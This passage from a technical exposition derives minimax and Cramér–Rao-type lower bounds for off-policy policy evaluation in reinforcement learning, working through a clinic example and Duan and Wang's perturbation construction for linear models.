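where $\mathbb E_x$ averages over next states drawn from $p(\cdot|x)$. Set the budget so that the sum equals 1. KL is then about ½, and Pinsker's inequality keeps the dataset TV at or below about ½.

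By the value-difference identity, the gap is to first order

$$v'-v\approx\sum_xd(x)\,\mathbb E_x\big[g_x\,(V-\mathbb E_xV)\big].$$

Here $V$ is the target policy's value function at the next step, and subtracting its mean changes nothing because $g_x$ averages to zero.

Now apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice. Within a row, it gives

$$\mathbb E_x[g_x(V-\mathbb E_xV)]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_x[g_x^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x(V)},$$

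with equality when $g_x$ is proportional to $V-\mathbb E_xV$. The best perturbation therefore raises the probability of each next state in proportion to how far its value lies above the row's average, and lowers the others in the same way.

It remains to divide the budget among the rows. Multiply and divide each term by $\sqrt{Nw(x)}$ and apply the inequality to the sum:

$$\sum_x\sqrt{Nw(x)\mathbb E_x[g_x^2]}\cdot\frac{d(x)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x(V)}}{\sqrt{Nw(x)}}\ \le\ 1\cdot\sqrt{\sum_x\frac{d(x)^2}{Nw(x)}\mathrm{Var}_x(V)}.$$

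Equality requires a tilt whose scale in each row is proportional to $d(x)/w(x)$, the target occupancy divided by the data occupancy. The hardest perturbation is therefore

$$p'(s'|x)=p(s'|x)\left[1+\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt N}\,\frac{d(x)}{w(x)}\,\big(V(s')-\mathbb E_xV\big)\right],$$

$$\text{with}\quad\sigma^2=\sum_x\frac{d(x)^2}{w(x)}\,\mathrm{Var}_x(V),$$

and the value gap is approximately $\sigma/\sqrt N$. With TV at most about ½, the expected error on the worse instance is at least about $\sigma/(4\sqrt N)$. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower floor for any other budget.

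Each factor in $\sigma^2$ has a concrete meaning:

- $\mathrm{Var}_x(V)$ measures how much the next state matters. It is zero when the next state is certain, and also when all possible next states have the same value.
- $d(x)$ is how often the target policy relies on the row. It appears squared because it multiplies the error, and $\sigma^2$ is on the scale of squared error.
- $w(x)$ is how much of the log describes the row. Halving it doubles the row's contribution.

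The same $\sigma$ determines the plug-in estimator's standard error. To first order, the estimator's error is a sum over rows, in which row $x$ contributes $d(x)$ times the error in estimating $\mathbb E_xV$ from about $Nw(x)$ recorded next states. Each of those estimates has variance $\mathrm{Var}_x(V)/(Nw(x))$, and errors in different rows are uncorrelated to first order, so the total variance is $\sigma^2/N$. The hardest perturbation therefore moves the value by one standard error of the plug-in estimate.

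### The clinic as a two-row problem

Suppose the clinic followed 100 patients for three months, so $N=300$, and the cure rates can change from month to month. Only the rows for the intensive course in the first and second months contribute to $\sigma^2$, because a cure in the third month comes too late to count.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Target occupancy $d$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected visits in the log, $Nw$ | 20 | 13.2 |
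| Value after cure, and after no cure | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Variance of the next value | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| Contribution to $\sigma^2/N$ | 0.0281 | 0.0047 |

The contributions add up to 0.0329, so the gap should be about $\sqrt{0.0329}\approx0.181$ healthy months. The perturbation raises the cure probability from 0.5 to 0.603 in the first month and to 0.552 in the second. The exact values are 1.25 and 1.426, a gap of 0.176, so the first-order approximation is 3% too high. The KL divergence is 0.51, and every estimator has an expected error of at least about 0.044 healthy months in one of the two cases.

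Other ways to spend the same budget do worse, though some only slightly.

| Perturbation | Rise in first-month cure rate | Rise in second-month cure rate | First-order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.181 |
| Same rise in both months | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.174 |
| First month only | 0.112 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Half the budget on each row | 0.079 | 0.097 | 0.167 |
| Second month only | 0 | 0.138 | 0.069 |

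The formula gives invalid probabilities when the log is very small, because the tilt grows as the number of patients falls. With four patients, the first-month cure probability would exceed 1. A finite-sample version of the theorem therefore needs a minimum sample size.

If the clinic knows that the cure rate is the same every month, the perturbation has to change all three months together. The log then has about 42 relevant visits, and raising the common rate by a small amount $e$ changes the value by about $2e$. The standard error falls from 0.181 to 0.154 because visits from all three months now help estimate the same rate.

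Yin and Wang used the same centred tilt in 2021, in a lower bound for offline policy learning, where the task is to find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one. Their perturbation multiplies each probability by

$$1+\frac{V^*(s')-\mathbb E_xV^*}{8\sqrt{\zeta\,n(x)\,\mathrm{Var}_x(V^*)}},$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal policy's value function, $n(x)$ is the number of visits to the row and $\zeta$ is $H$ divided by the smallest nonzero occupancy in the data. Subtracting the mean keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

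This scale differs from the one derived above because dividing by $\sqrt{n(x)\mathrm{Var}_x(V^*)}$ gives every row the same share of the budget, regardless of how much the policy's value depends on it. The factor $\zeta$ is at least the number of rows with data, so it keeps the total small, but it can waste much of the budget when few rows affect the value. In the clinic example, $\zeta$ is about 34, although only two rows do. For evaluating a fixed policy, scaling by $d(x)/w(x)$ gives at least as large a gap for the same total budget.

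### Local minimax bounds for policy evaluation

Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, turn the hardest perturbation into a theorem about each individual instance. Their setting is the one that Pananjady and Wainwright used, with a fixed policy, $N$ simulated transitions from every state, and the largest error over all states as the measure. Their local risk at an instance $M$ is

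$$\sup_{M'}\ \inf_{\hat V}\ \max_{Q\in\{M,M'\}}\ \sqrt N\;\mathbb E_Q\big\|\hat V-V_Q\big\|_\infty,$$

where $V_Q$ is the value function under $Q$. For each alternative $M'$, the estimator may be designed for that particular pair. The risk is therefore the best two-point bound that includes $M$. An estimator that always answers with the values in $M$ gains nothing, since it fails on $M'$.

Their alternative is the tilt derived above, adapted to discounting. Let $U(s_0,s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ from a starting state $s_0$. Khamaru and colleagues choose the $s_0$ that maximizes

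$$\nu^2=\sum_sU(s_0,s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\,\big|\,s\big]$$

and multiply each probability by

$$1+\frac{U(s_0,s)}{\nu\sqrt{2N}}\Big(V(s')-\mathbb E\big[V(s')\,\big|\,s\big]\Big).$$

The simulator samples every state equally often, so the data occupancy is constant and drops out. The local risk is at least a universal constant times $\gamma\nu+\varrho_M$, where $\varrho_M$ is the corresponding term for noisy rewards. This result requires $N$ to exceed a threshold that is at least of order $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, partly to keep the tilted probabilities nonnegative.

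In the earlier two-state example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.90$, $\gamma\nu$ is about 7.5. With $N=900$ visits, $\gamma\nu/\sqrt N$ is about 0.25. This agrees with the plug-in estimator's expected absolute error of about 0.2, since a normal error averages 0.8 standard deviations in absolute value.

Khamaru and colleagues also find the exact limiting risk. They take the worst-case risk over all instances within distance $c/\sqrt N$ of $M$, let $N$ go to infinity, and then let $c$ grow. The limit is the expected largest absolute entry of a normal random vector whose covariance depends on $M$. It equals $\gamma\nu+\varrho_M$ up to constants and a factor of order $\sqrt{\log D}$, where $D$ is the number of states.

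Temporal difference (TD) learning moves each state's estimated value towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Averaging the successive estimates reaches this limit asymptotically if the step sizes decay suitably, but this optimality can fail at practical sample sizes. On two-state chains, with $N$ equal to $8/(1-\gamma)^2$ or $8/(1-\gamma)^3$ and 1,000 trials per setting, the error of averaged TD was larger relative to the lower bound when $\gamma$ was closer to 1.

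A variance-reduced version does better. At the start of each epoch, it uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average update at the current value estimate, then uses that average to cancel much of the noise in later updates. Its error matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once $N$ exceeds order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, again up to logarithmic factors. Khamaru and colleagues left open whether the sample-size thresholds for the lower bound and the algorithm are necessary.

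### Unbiased, regular and arbitrary estimators

The quantity $\sigma^2/N$ also appears in the Cramér–Rao bound, which applies to a family of distributions indexed by a parameter $\theta$. Under this bound, an unbiased estimator's variance is at least the squared derivative of the target with respect to $\theta$ divided by the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the data distribution changes with $\theta$.

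For the family $p(1+\theta g)$ at $\theta=0$, the derivative is $\sum_xd(x)\mathbb E_x[g_xV]$ and the information is $\sum_xNw(x)\mathbb E_x[g_x^2]$. Maximizing the bound over $g$ is the same Cauchy–Schwarz problem as before, with the same solution and a maximum of $\sigma^2/N$. The hardest perturbation therefore also points along the hardest one-parameter family through $M$. Khamaru and colleagues trace the idea of a hardest one-parameter family to Charles Stein.

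Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the Cramér–Rao bound for finite MDPs. In the form that Yin and colleagues give, any unbiased estimator based on $K$ episodes satisfies

$$K\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat v)\ \ge\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\left[\frac{d_h^\pi(s_h,a_h)^2}{d_h^\mu(s_h,a_h)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h+V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})\,\big|\,s_h,a_h\big)\right].$$

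The expectation is over the logged data, so it cancels one factor of $d_h^\mu$ and leaves the squared target occupancy divided by the data occupancy. Random rewards add their own variance.

The bound holds for every $K$, but only for unbiased estimators, which is a serious restriction. The plug-in estimator is generally biased in small samples, for instance because the log may contain no data for some row. Yin and colleagues show that its mean squared error nevertheless converges to the bound, with a relative excess of order $\sqrt{\log K/K}$ and a further term of order $1/K^2$.

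Other sensible estimators do not reach the bound. State marginalized importance sampling, for example, estimates how often the target policy visits each state but still reweights recorded actions by their probability ratios. The reweighting adds a second variance term that shrinks at the same rate as the bound, so the estimator's large-sample variance stays above the bound by a constant factor. The figures below for the clinic are large-sample variances multiplied by the number of patients.

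| Estimator | Variance times number of patients |
|---|---|
| Plug-in, equal to the Cramér–Rao bound | 3.3 |
| State marginalized importance sampling | 9.9 |
| Importance sampling over whole trajectories | 14.7 |

Kallus and Uehara extended the theory to continuous states and actions, where no finite list of probabilities describes the kernel. Their efficiency bounds, published in 2020, limit the asymptotic variance of regular estimators. An estimator is regular if shifting the instance by order $1/\sqrt N$ doesn't change the limiting distribution of its scaled error. The rule "always answer 1.25" isn't regular, because every such shift changes its scaled error.

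For MDPs with a time-dependent kernel, the efficiency bound has the same form as Jiang and Li's, with ratios of densities in place of ratios of probabilities. Without the Markov assumption, the product of all past action ratios replaces the occupancy ratio. In the clinic example, this raises the bound from 3.3 to 5.9 because only patients who had the intensive course in both months provide evidence of how well it works the second time, whereas in an MDP, patients who started on the standard drug also provide evidence.

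Kallus and Uehara's estimator, double reinforcement learning, combines an estimated Q-function with an estimated occupancy ratio. The errors in these two estimates enter the estimator's error as a product, so the estimator attains the efficiency bound even if each estimate converges only slightly faster than $N^{-1/4}$.

A classical theorem of Hájek and Le Cam shows that, in smooth finite-dimensional models, no estimator's worst-case risk over a neighbourhood of size $c/\sqrt N$ can be smaller in the limit than the Cramér–Rao variance implies. An estimator can still beat the bound at a single instance, as "always answer 1.25" does, but its risk is then higher at nearby instances. On this basis, Yin and colleagues call the plug-in estimator locally minimax optimal.

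The theorem also gives a larger constant than the two-point method. Its asymptotic lower bound on expected absolute error is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt N$, which the plug-in estimator attains, whereas the hardest pair and Pinsker's inequality give $0.25\,\sigma/\sqrt N$. For the clinic's 100 patients, these are about 0.145 and 0.045 healthy months.

| Bound | Estimators covered | Sample size | What attains it |
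|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Li | Unbiased | Any | Plug-in, in the limit |
| Kallus and Uehara | Regular | Limit | Double reinforcement learning |
| Khamaru and colleagues, limiting version | All, judged over nearby instances | Limit | Averaged TD learning |
| Khamaru and colleagues, finite version | All, judged on the hardest pair | Above a threshold | Variance-reduced TD learning, up to logarithms |

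### When the target is the whole distribution of rewards

A clinic that also cares about the risk of very bad outcomes may need to know more than the expected number of healthy months. Distributional policy evaluation estimates the whole probability distribution of the return, which is a trajectory's total discounted reward. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove a local asymptotic minimax bound for this problem in *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They approximate the return's distribution by one over equally spaced values, with cumulative probabilities that depend linearly on features of the state.

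In the lower bound, a hard perturbation can change the transition matrix, how often the data contain each state, and the probabilities of the rewards that follow each transition. Jin and colleagues describe the reward perturbation as their addition to an earlier construction for ordinary TD learning. It acts on the probabilities in the approximate return distribution. Replacing a guaranteed reward of ½ with an equal chance of 0 or 1 leaves every policy's value the same but changes the distribution of its return. A proof that perturbed only transitions and expected rewards would miss this source of difficulty.

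The resulting limit again has the form of a Cramér–Rao variance, summed over all the parameters of the return distribution. It applies to the error in estimating the solution of the approximate equations and does not include the distance between that solution and the true return distribution.

Their baseline algorithm matches the limit in its leading term, but only once the sample is large. A variance-reduced version removes that requirement. For an error of $\varepsilon$ in a weighted 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, it needs on the order of

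$$\frac{\|\theta^\star\|^2+1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\lambda_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\|\theta^\star\|$ is a scaled norm of the true parameters and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is small when the data barely vary in some direction. The count doesn't grow with the number of values in the approximation once there are at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ of them. Estimating the expected return with linear features has a sample complexity of the same form, so by this measure learning the whole distribution is no harder than learning its mean. The samples come either from a simulator or from a single trajectory of the policy under evaluation, so the result doesn't cover data logged under a different policy.

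## A full construction for linear models

In a finite MDP with no structure, data about one state-action pair contain no information about any other. A hospital that records age, blood pressure and dozens of test results almost never sees the same state twice, so bounds for unstructured MDPs become useless there. Linear models use a limited number of features to share information between pairs. Duan and Wang carry out the full two-point argument for these models and compare the resulting lower bound with the error of a practical estimator.

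### Features, closure and covariance

A feature map $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state-action pair with $d$ numbers, such as the patient's age, a severity score and the dose. The function class $\mathcal F$ contains all linear functions $f(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w$. A finite table is the special case with one feature per pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

Duan and Wang assume that $\mathcal F$ contains the constant functions and the expected reward. They also assume closure, which means that if $f$ is in $\mathcal F$, so is its expected value one step later under the target policy. For example, if severity is a feature, then next month's expected severity must be a linear function of this month's features. Closure makes every Q-function of the target policy linear, because the last one is the expected reward and each earlier one is the expected reward plus an expected next value.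 Closure is stronger than assuming only that those Q-functions are linear, because it applies to every $f$ in $\mathcal F$.

They number the steps from 0 to $H$, so an episode has $H$ transitions and $H+1$ rewards, each between 0 and 1. The log contains $K$ independent episodes, so $N=KH$. Two quantities summarize the data and the target policy. The data covariance is

$$\Sigma=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac1H\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Big],$$

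and the horizon-weighted target feature vector is

$$\nu=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}(H-h)\,\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)].$$

For any vector $x$, the number $x^\top\Sigma x$ is the average of $(\phi^\top x)^2$ over the logged pairs. It is small when the log contains little information in the direction $x$. The weight $H-h$ in $\nu$ is the largest total reward that can still depend on the transition at step $h$.

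### The theorem

Theorem 3 applies around any instance $M$ that satisfies two conditions:

- **Good and bad next states.** There is a set $\mathcal S_+$ of states from which the target policy earns at least three quarters of the maximum remaining reward, $V_h(s)\ge\frac34(H-h+1)$, and a set $\mathcal S_-$ from which it earns at most one quarter.
- **Overlap.** Let $m(s')$ be the smallest probability, over all current states, that the behaviour policy's action leads to $s'$. The sums of $m(s')$ over $\mathcal S_+$ and over $\mathcal S_-$, written $m_+$ and $m_-$, are both at least some $c>0$.

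The second condition means that the logged process can jump to a good or a bad state from anywhere. Duan and Wang take the behaviour policy to be deterministic to simplify the notation. For large enough $N$ and any estimator $\hat v$, some instance $M'$ close to $M$ then satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M'}\left(|\hat v-v(M')|\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt c}{24}\sqrt{\frac{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}{N}}\right)\ \ge\ \frac16,$$

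with $\nu$ and $\Sigma$ computed in $M'$. "Close" means a per-step TV of at most order $\sqrt{cd/N}$ at every state-action pair, so this is a local minimax bound.

### Moving probability from good states to bad ones

The alternative kernel in the proof is

$$p'(s'|s,a)=p(s'|s,a)-\phi(s,a)^\top x\;\Delta q(s'),$$

$$\Delta q(s')=\begin{cases}m_-\,m(s') & s'\in\mathcal S_+\\ -m_+\,m(s') & s'\in\mathcal S_-\\ 0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

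where $x$ is a vector to choose later. (Duan and Wang include $x$ in the definition of $\Delta q$.) Where $\phi(s,a)^\top x$ is positive, the perturbation takes probability from good next states and gives it to bad ones. Where it is negative, probability moves the other way.

The changes sum to zero, because $\Delta q$ adds up to $m_-m_+$ over the good states and to $-m_+m_-$ over the bad ones. They also preserve closure, because for any $f$ in $\mathcal F$, the perturbation changes the expected next value of $f$ by $-\phi(s,a)^\top x$ times a number that doesn't depend on $(s,a)$. This change is linear in the features, so the new expected value is still in $\mathcal F$.

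The per-step TV is $|\phi(s,a)^\top x|\,m_+m_-$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\phi(s,a)^\top x|\ \le\ \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\;\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}.$$

The first square root contains the pair's leverage, which measures how unusual its features are compared with those in the log. Leverage averages $d$ over the logged pairs, and Duan and Wang assume it is at most $C_1d$ for some constant $C_1$. The per-step TV is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ when $x^\top\Sigma x$ is of order $1/N$.

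### The likelihood ratio

Let $\Lambda_i$ be the relative amount by which the perturbation lowers the probability of the $i$-th recorded transition:

$$\Lambda_i=\frac{\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top x\;\Delta q(s_i')}{p(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}.$$

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio $P'(D)/P(D)$ is then $\sum_i\log(1-\Lambda_i)$. When every $|\Lambda_i|$ is at most ½, this is at least

$$-\sum_i\Lambda_i-\sum_i\Lambda_i^2.$$

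If $M$ is true, each $\Lambda_i$ has mean zero given everything recorded before its next state, because the changes in probability sum to zero. The first sum is therefore a martingale, a running total whose next increment has mean zero given the past. Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that a martingale moves far from its starting value, using the size of its increments and their total conditional variance.

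The overlap condition controls that variance. Every logged transition has probability at least $m(s')$, so dividing by $p(s_i'|s_i,a_i)$ cannot make the relative change large. The conditional variance of $\Lambda_i$ is at most

$$(\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top x)^2\,m_+m_-(m_++m_-).$$

Duan and Wang limit the perturbation to

$$x^\top\Sigma x\ \le\ \frac{1}{16\,N\,m_+m_-(m_++m_-)}$$

and require $N\ge12C_1dH/c$. The first sum is then at most about 0.57 with probability at least 5/8, and the sum of squares is at most about 0.11 with probability at least 7/8. Both hold together with probability at least ½. Since $0.57+0.11$ is just below $\log2\approx0.69$, the likelihood ratio is at least ½ with probability at least ½. Their likelihood-ratio lemma then gives the 1/6 in the theorem.

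The KL chain rule gives a stronger result from the same perturbation, with less work. The expected sum of the $\Lambda_i$ is zero and the expected sum of their squares is at most 1/16, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P')\le1/16$. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV distance between the two dataset distributions is at most 0.18. This raises the lower bound on the probability of a large error on one of the two instances from 1/6 to 0.41.

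### The best direction

The value-difference identity converts the perturbation into a value gap. At step $h$, good and bad next states differ in value by at least $\frac12(H-h)$, and the perturbation moves probability $\phi^\top x\,m_+m_-$ between them. Adding up the steps gives

$$v-v'\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,m_+m_-\,\nu'^\top x,$$

where $\nu'$ is the target feature vector in the perturbed instance. For small perturbations $\nu'$ is close to $\nu$, so the problem is to maximize $\nu^\top x$ subject to the limit on $x^\top\Sigma x$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the solution is

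$$x^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\nu}{4\sqrt N\,\sqrt{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}\,\sqrt{m_+m_-(m_++m_-)}}.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shifts the perturbation towards directions about which the logged data contain little information. In the tabular case, $\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu$ is the target policy's horizon-weighted occupancy of $(s,a)$ divided by that pair's share of the data, similar to the occupancy ratio in the previous section's hardest perturbation.

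Substituting $x^*$ gives a gap of at least about

$$\frac18\sqrt{\frac c2}\sqrt{\frac{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}{N}}\ \approx\ 0.088\sqrt{\frac{c\,\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}{N}}.$$

The lemma requires a gap of at least $\rho+\rho'$, the sum of the error floors claimed for the two instances. Each floor has the constant 1/24, so together they use 0.083 of the available 0.088. The remaining 6% must cover the differences in $\nu$ and $\Sigma$ between the two instances, which is one reason the theorem requires a large $N$.

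### A chi-square divergence restricted to the function class

The floor can also be expressed in terms of functions $f=\phi^\top w$. The ratio $\nu^\top w/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ is the function's horizon-weighted total under the target policy divided by its typical size in the log. The ratio's largest value over all $w$ is $\sqrt{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}$. The floor is therefore large when some function in the class is nearly zero throughout the log but not along the target policy's path.

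Let $d_\pi$ be the target policy's occupancy with step $h$ weighted in proportion to $H-h$, and let $d_\mu$ be the distribution of logged pairs. Duan and Wang define the restricted chi-square divergence as

$$\chi^2_{\mathcal F}(d_\pi,d_\mu)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{(\mathbb E_{d_\pi}f)^2}{\mathbb E_{d_\mu}f^2}-1.$$

The weights $H-h$ add up to $H(H+1)/2$, so

$$\sqrt{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}=\frac{H(H+1)}2\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal F}(d_\pi,d_\mu)}.$$

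If $\mathcal F$ contains every function, the supremum is attained at $f=d_\pi/d_\mu$ and the definition gives the ordinary chi-square divergence. A smaller class cannot increase the divergence. Suppose the logged data cover only patients of one blood type, the target policy will treat patients of another, and no feature depends on blood type. The ordinary divergence is then infinite, but the restricted divergence does not depend on blood type. Leaving blood type out is justified because the closure assumption rules out instances in which it affects the expected next features.

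### The matching upper bound

Fitted Q-iteration starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it uses linear regression to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state from the features of the current state-action pair. The value estimate is the average of the fitted Q-function for step 0 over the starting distribution. Duan and Wang prove that, with linear features and a standard ridge penalty, this estimate is the same as that of a plug-in estimator that fits a matrix to predict the next features. The transition model implied by this matrix may contain negative probabilities, but the estimate uses the model only to compute averages.

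The estimator's error satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat v-v|\ \le\ \sqrt{\bar\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\nu}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2N}}+C\,\frac{dH^{3.5}\ln(12dH/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $\bar\nu$ is $\nu$ with weights $H-h+1$ instead of $H-h$ and with the final step included. The constant $C$ depends on the conditioning of the features. The bound requires $N$ to be at least of order $dH^3$, again up to logarithmic and conditioning factors. When $N$ is this large, a contraction property of Markov processes keeps estimation errors from growing exponentially over the horizon.

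This form of the bound holds if the kernel changes from step to step, or if $\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ is nonnegative for every two state-action pairs, as it is in a finite table. Otherwise, Duan and Wang prove a weaker bound that adds the separate norms $(H-h+1)\sqrt{\nu_h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu_h}$, where $\nu_h$ is the target policy's mean feature vector at step $h$. The sum is larger when those vectors point in different directions.

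The leading terms of the upper and lower bounds depend on $N$ and on the mismatch in the same way, but differ by constants and by $\sqrt c$. The number of features $d$ appears explicitly only in the term of order $1/N$, because the estimator has to be accurate in just one direction, that of the target policy's features.

### A two-state example

Duan and Wang illustrate the mismatch with a good state and a bad state. Under the target policy, the process never leaves its current state, and it earns reward 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The target policy's features are $(1,0)$ in the good state and $(0,1)$ in the bad state, while the behaviour policy's are $(z,1-z)$ and $(1-z,z)$, respectively. Linearity implies that the behaviour policy's action keeps the process in its current state with probability $z$ and switches it with probability $1-z$.

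The log starts in each state half the time, and the target policy always starts in the good state. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}z^2-z+\frac12&z(1-z)\\ z(1-z)&z^2-z+\frac12\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $\frac14(2z-1)^2$. Since $\nu$ is $H(H+1)/2$ times $(1,0)$, only the top-left entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ matters. It equals $1+1/(2z-1)^2$, so

$$\sqrt{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}=\frac{H(H+1)}2\sqrt{1+\frac1{(2z-1)^2}}.$$

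The mismatch factor, the square root on the right, is about 2.24 at $z=0.75$ and 5.10 at $z=0.60$. The log never contains the target policy's actions, so the ordinary chi-square divergence is infinite and importance sampling is impossible. But the restricted divergence is only 4 at $z=0.75$ and 25 at $z=0.60$.

The factor arises because the optimal $x$ partly offsets changes in the recorded probabilities. For example, lowering the target policy's probability of staying in the good state from 1 to 0.99 would, by itself, also shift the recorded probabilities noticeably. The optimal $x$ offsets part of this shift by raising the probability of escaping from the bad state, which barely affects a policy that starts in the good state. The table uses $H=10$.

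| | $z=0.75$ | $z=0.60$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy: change in the chance of staying in the good state | −0.0100 | −0.0100 |
| Target policy: change in the chance of leaving the bad state | +0.0060 | +0.0092 |
| Log: change in the chance of a good next state, from the good state | −0.0060 | −0.0023 |
| Log: change in the chance of a good next state, from the bad state | +0.0020 | +0.0015 |
| Value gap | 0.52 | 0.52 |
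| Transitions at which total KL reaches ½ | 9,400 | 62,400 |

Detecting the same gap in value therefore takes very different amounts of data in the two logs. At $z=0.5$, the behaviour policy's features are $(0.5,0.5)$ in both states, so only the sum of the two unknown probabilities can be estimated from the log. Lowering one and raising the other by the same amount leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

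For the transition counts in the table, the two-point bound implies an error of at least 0.26 with probability at least ¼ in one of the two instances. The formula in Theorem 3 gives only 0.026 for $z=0.75$ and 0.030 for $z=0.60$, with probability 1/6. The theorem's proof uses a perturbation more than four times smaller than necessary, and its bound on the gap includes only half of the difference in value between the good and bad states.

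The leading term of the upper bound at confidence 5/6 is about 67 times the theorem's lower bound for $z=0.60$ and about 84 times for $z=0.75$. The bounds match in rate, but they are too far apart to determine a sample size.

Duan and Wang's computable confidence bound holds even if the behaviour policy adapted to earlier data. It replaces $\nu_h$ and $\Sigma$ with estimates and adds a factor of order $\sqrt d$ and logarithms. With $z=0.60$, 62,400 transitions, a ridge penalty of 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 146. The true value cannot exceed 11, so the bound gives no information at this sample size.

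### How large "large enough" is

The appendix gives a sufficient sample size for the lower bound:

$$N\ \ge\ 200\,\kappa_1\,c^{-3}\,C_1d\,H^2\;\nu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu_0,$$

where $\nu_0$ is the target policy's mean feature vector at step 0 and $\kappa_1\ge1$ is a condition number comparing the features of the logged and target processes. In the two-state example with $H=10$, this requires at least 32 million transitions for $z=0.75$ and 211 million for $z=0.60$. The direct calculation above needed only thousands. The requirement comes from replacing $\nu'$ and $\Sigma'$ in the perturbed instance with $\nu$ and $\Sigma$ in general, and it is far from necessary in this case.

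### Overlap and long horizons

The two conditions on $M$ conflict over long horizons if the behaviour and target policies are the same. The overlap condition ensures that at least a share $m_++m_-\ge2c$ of the next-state probability is the same from every current state. We can therefore simulate two copies of the process, one from a good state and one from a bad state, so that they merge with probability at least $2c$ at each step. Their rewards differ by at most 1 per step until they merge, which takes at most $1/(2c)$ steps on average, so the values of any two states differ by at most $1/(2c)$.

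But the first condition requires the values of good and bad states to differ by about $H/2$ early in the episode, so $c$ can be at most about $1/H$. With $c=0.1$, for example, the values differ by at most 5, while a horizon of 100 requires a difference of about 50.

The theorem can still apply if $c$ shrinks with the horizon. When the policies are the same, $\sqrt{\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu}$ is of order $H^2$, so setting $c=1/H$ gives a lower bound of order $H^{3/2}/\sqrt N$. This agrees with the cubic dependence on the horizon found earlier. The leading term of the upper bound is of order $H^2/\sqrt N$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Its proof allows the next-state value to have the largest possible variance at every step, which cannot happen when the data come from the target policy.

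When the behaviour and target policies differ, the error can actually scale as $H^2/\sqrt N$. In the two-state example, $c$ is $1-z$ for $z$ above ½, whatever the horizon, because the behaviour policy keeps switching between states that the target policy never leaves. The analyst must estimate two nearly certain transitions from noisy ones, and an error in either direction affects all later rewards. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions.

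### Actions that the behaviour policy never takes

The overlap condition covers only the behaviour policy's actions. At any other action, $p(s'|s,a)$ may be zero where $m(s')$ is positive, and subtracting any amount there would make $p'$ negative. The appendix doesn't check this, although such actions are unavoidable when $c$ is fixed and the horizon is long. If the target policy's actions had the same overlap, the merging argument would also apply to the target policy and limit its values to a range of $1/(2c)$.

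The construction works in the two-state example. The first entry of $x^*$ is positive and the second is negative, so the perturbation lets the target policy occasionally leave each state. All probabilities remain between 0 and 1.

The construction fails if the target policy starts in each state with probability ½. Both entries of $x^*$ are then equal and positive, so the perturbation lowers the probability of a good next state everywhere. That probability is already zero for the target policy in the bad state, so the perturbation would make it negative. Reversing the sign would instead raise the probability of staying in the good state above 1.

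The rate still holds in this case because a different perturbation, which lowers only the probability of staying in the good state, gives a valid kernel. At the same level of detectability, the value gap is 89% of the formula's prediction at $z=0.75$ and 98% at $z=0.60$. A general proof would need either an overlap condition covering every action or a perturbation that leaves the zeros in $p$ unchanged.

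The sign also matters because the first version of the paper adds $\phi^\top x\,\Delta q$ to the kernel in its outline but subtracts it in the appendix. Only subtraction gives valid probabilities in the original example. The version that Duan and Wang published with Zeyu Jia at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning still adds the term in its outline.

Two other slips in the first version are harmless. The outline gives the value gap as $\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu/\sqrt N$, omitting the square root that appears in the theorem and results from substituting $x^*$. Lemma C.3 states that the likelihood ratio is at least ½ with probability *at most* ½, but its proof shows that this probability is *at least* ½, as the argument requires.

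### Sharper results for the same model

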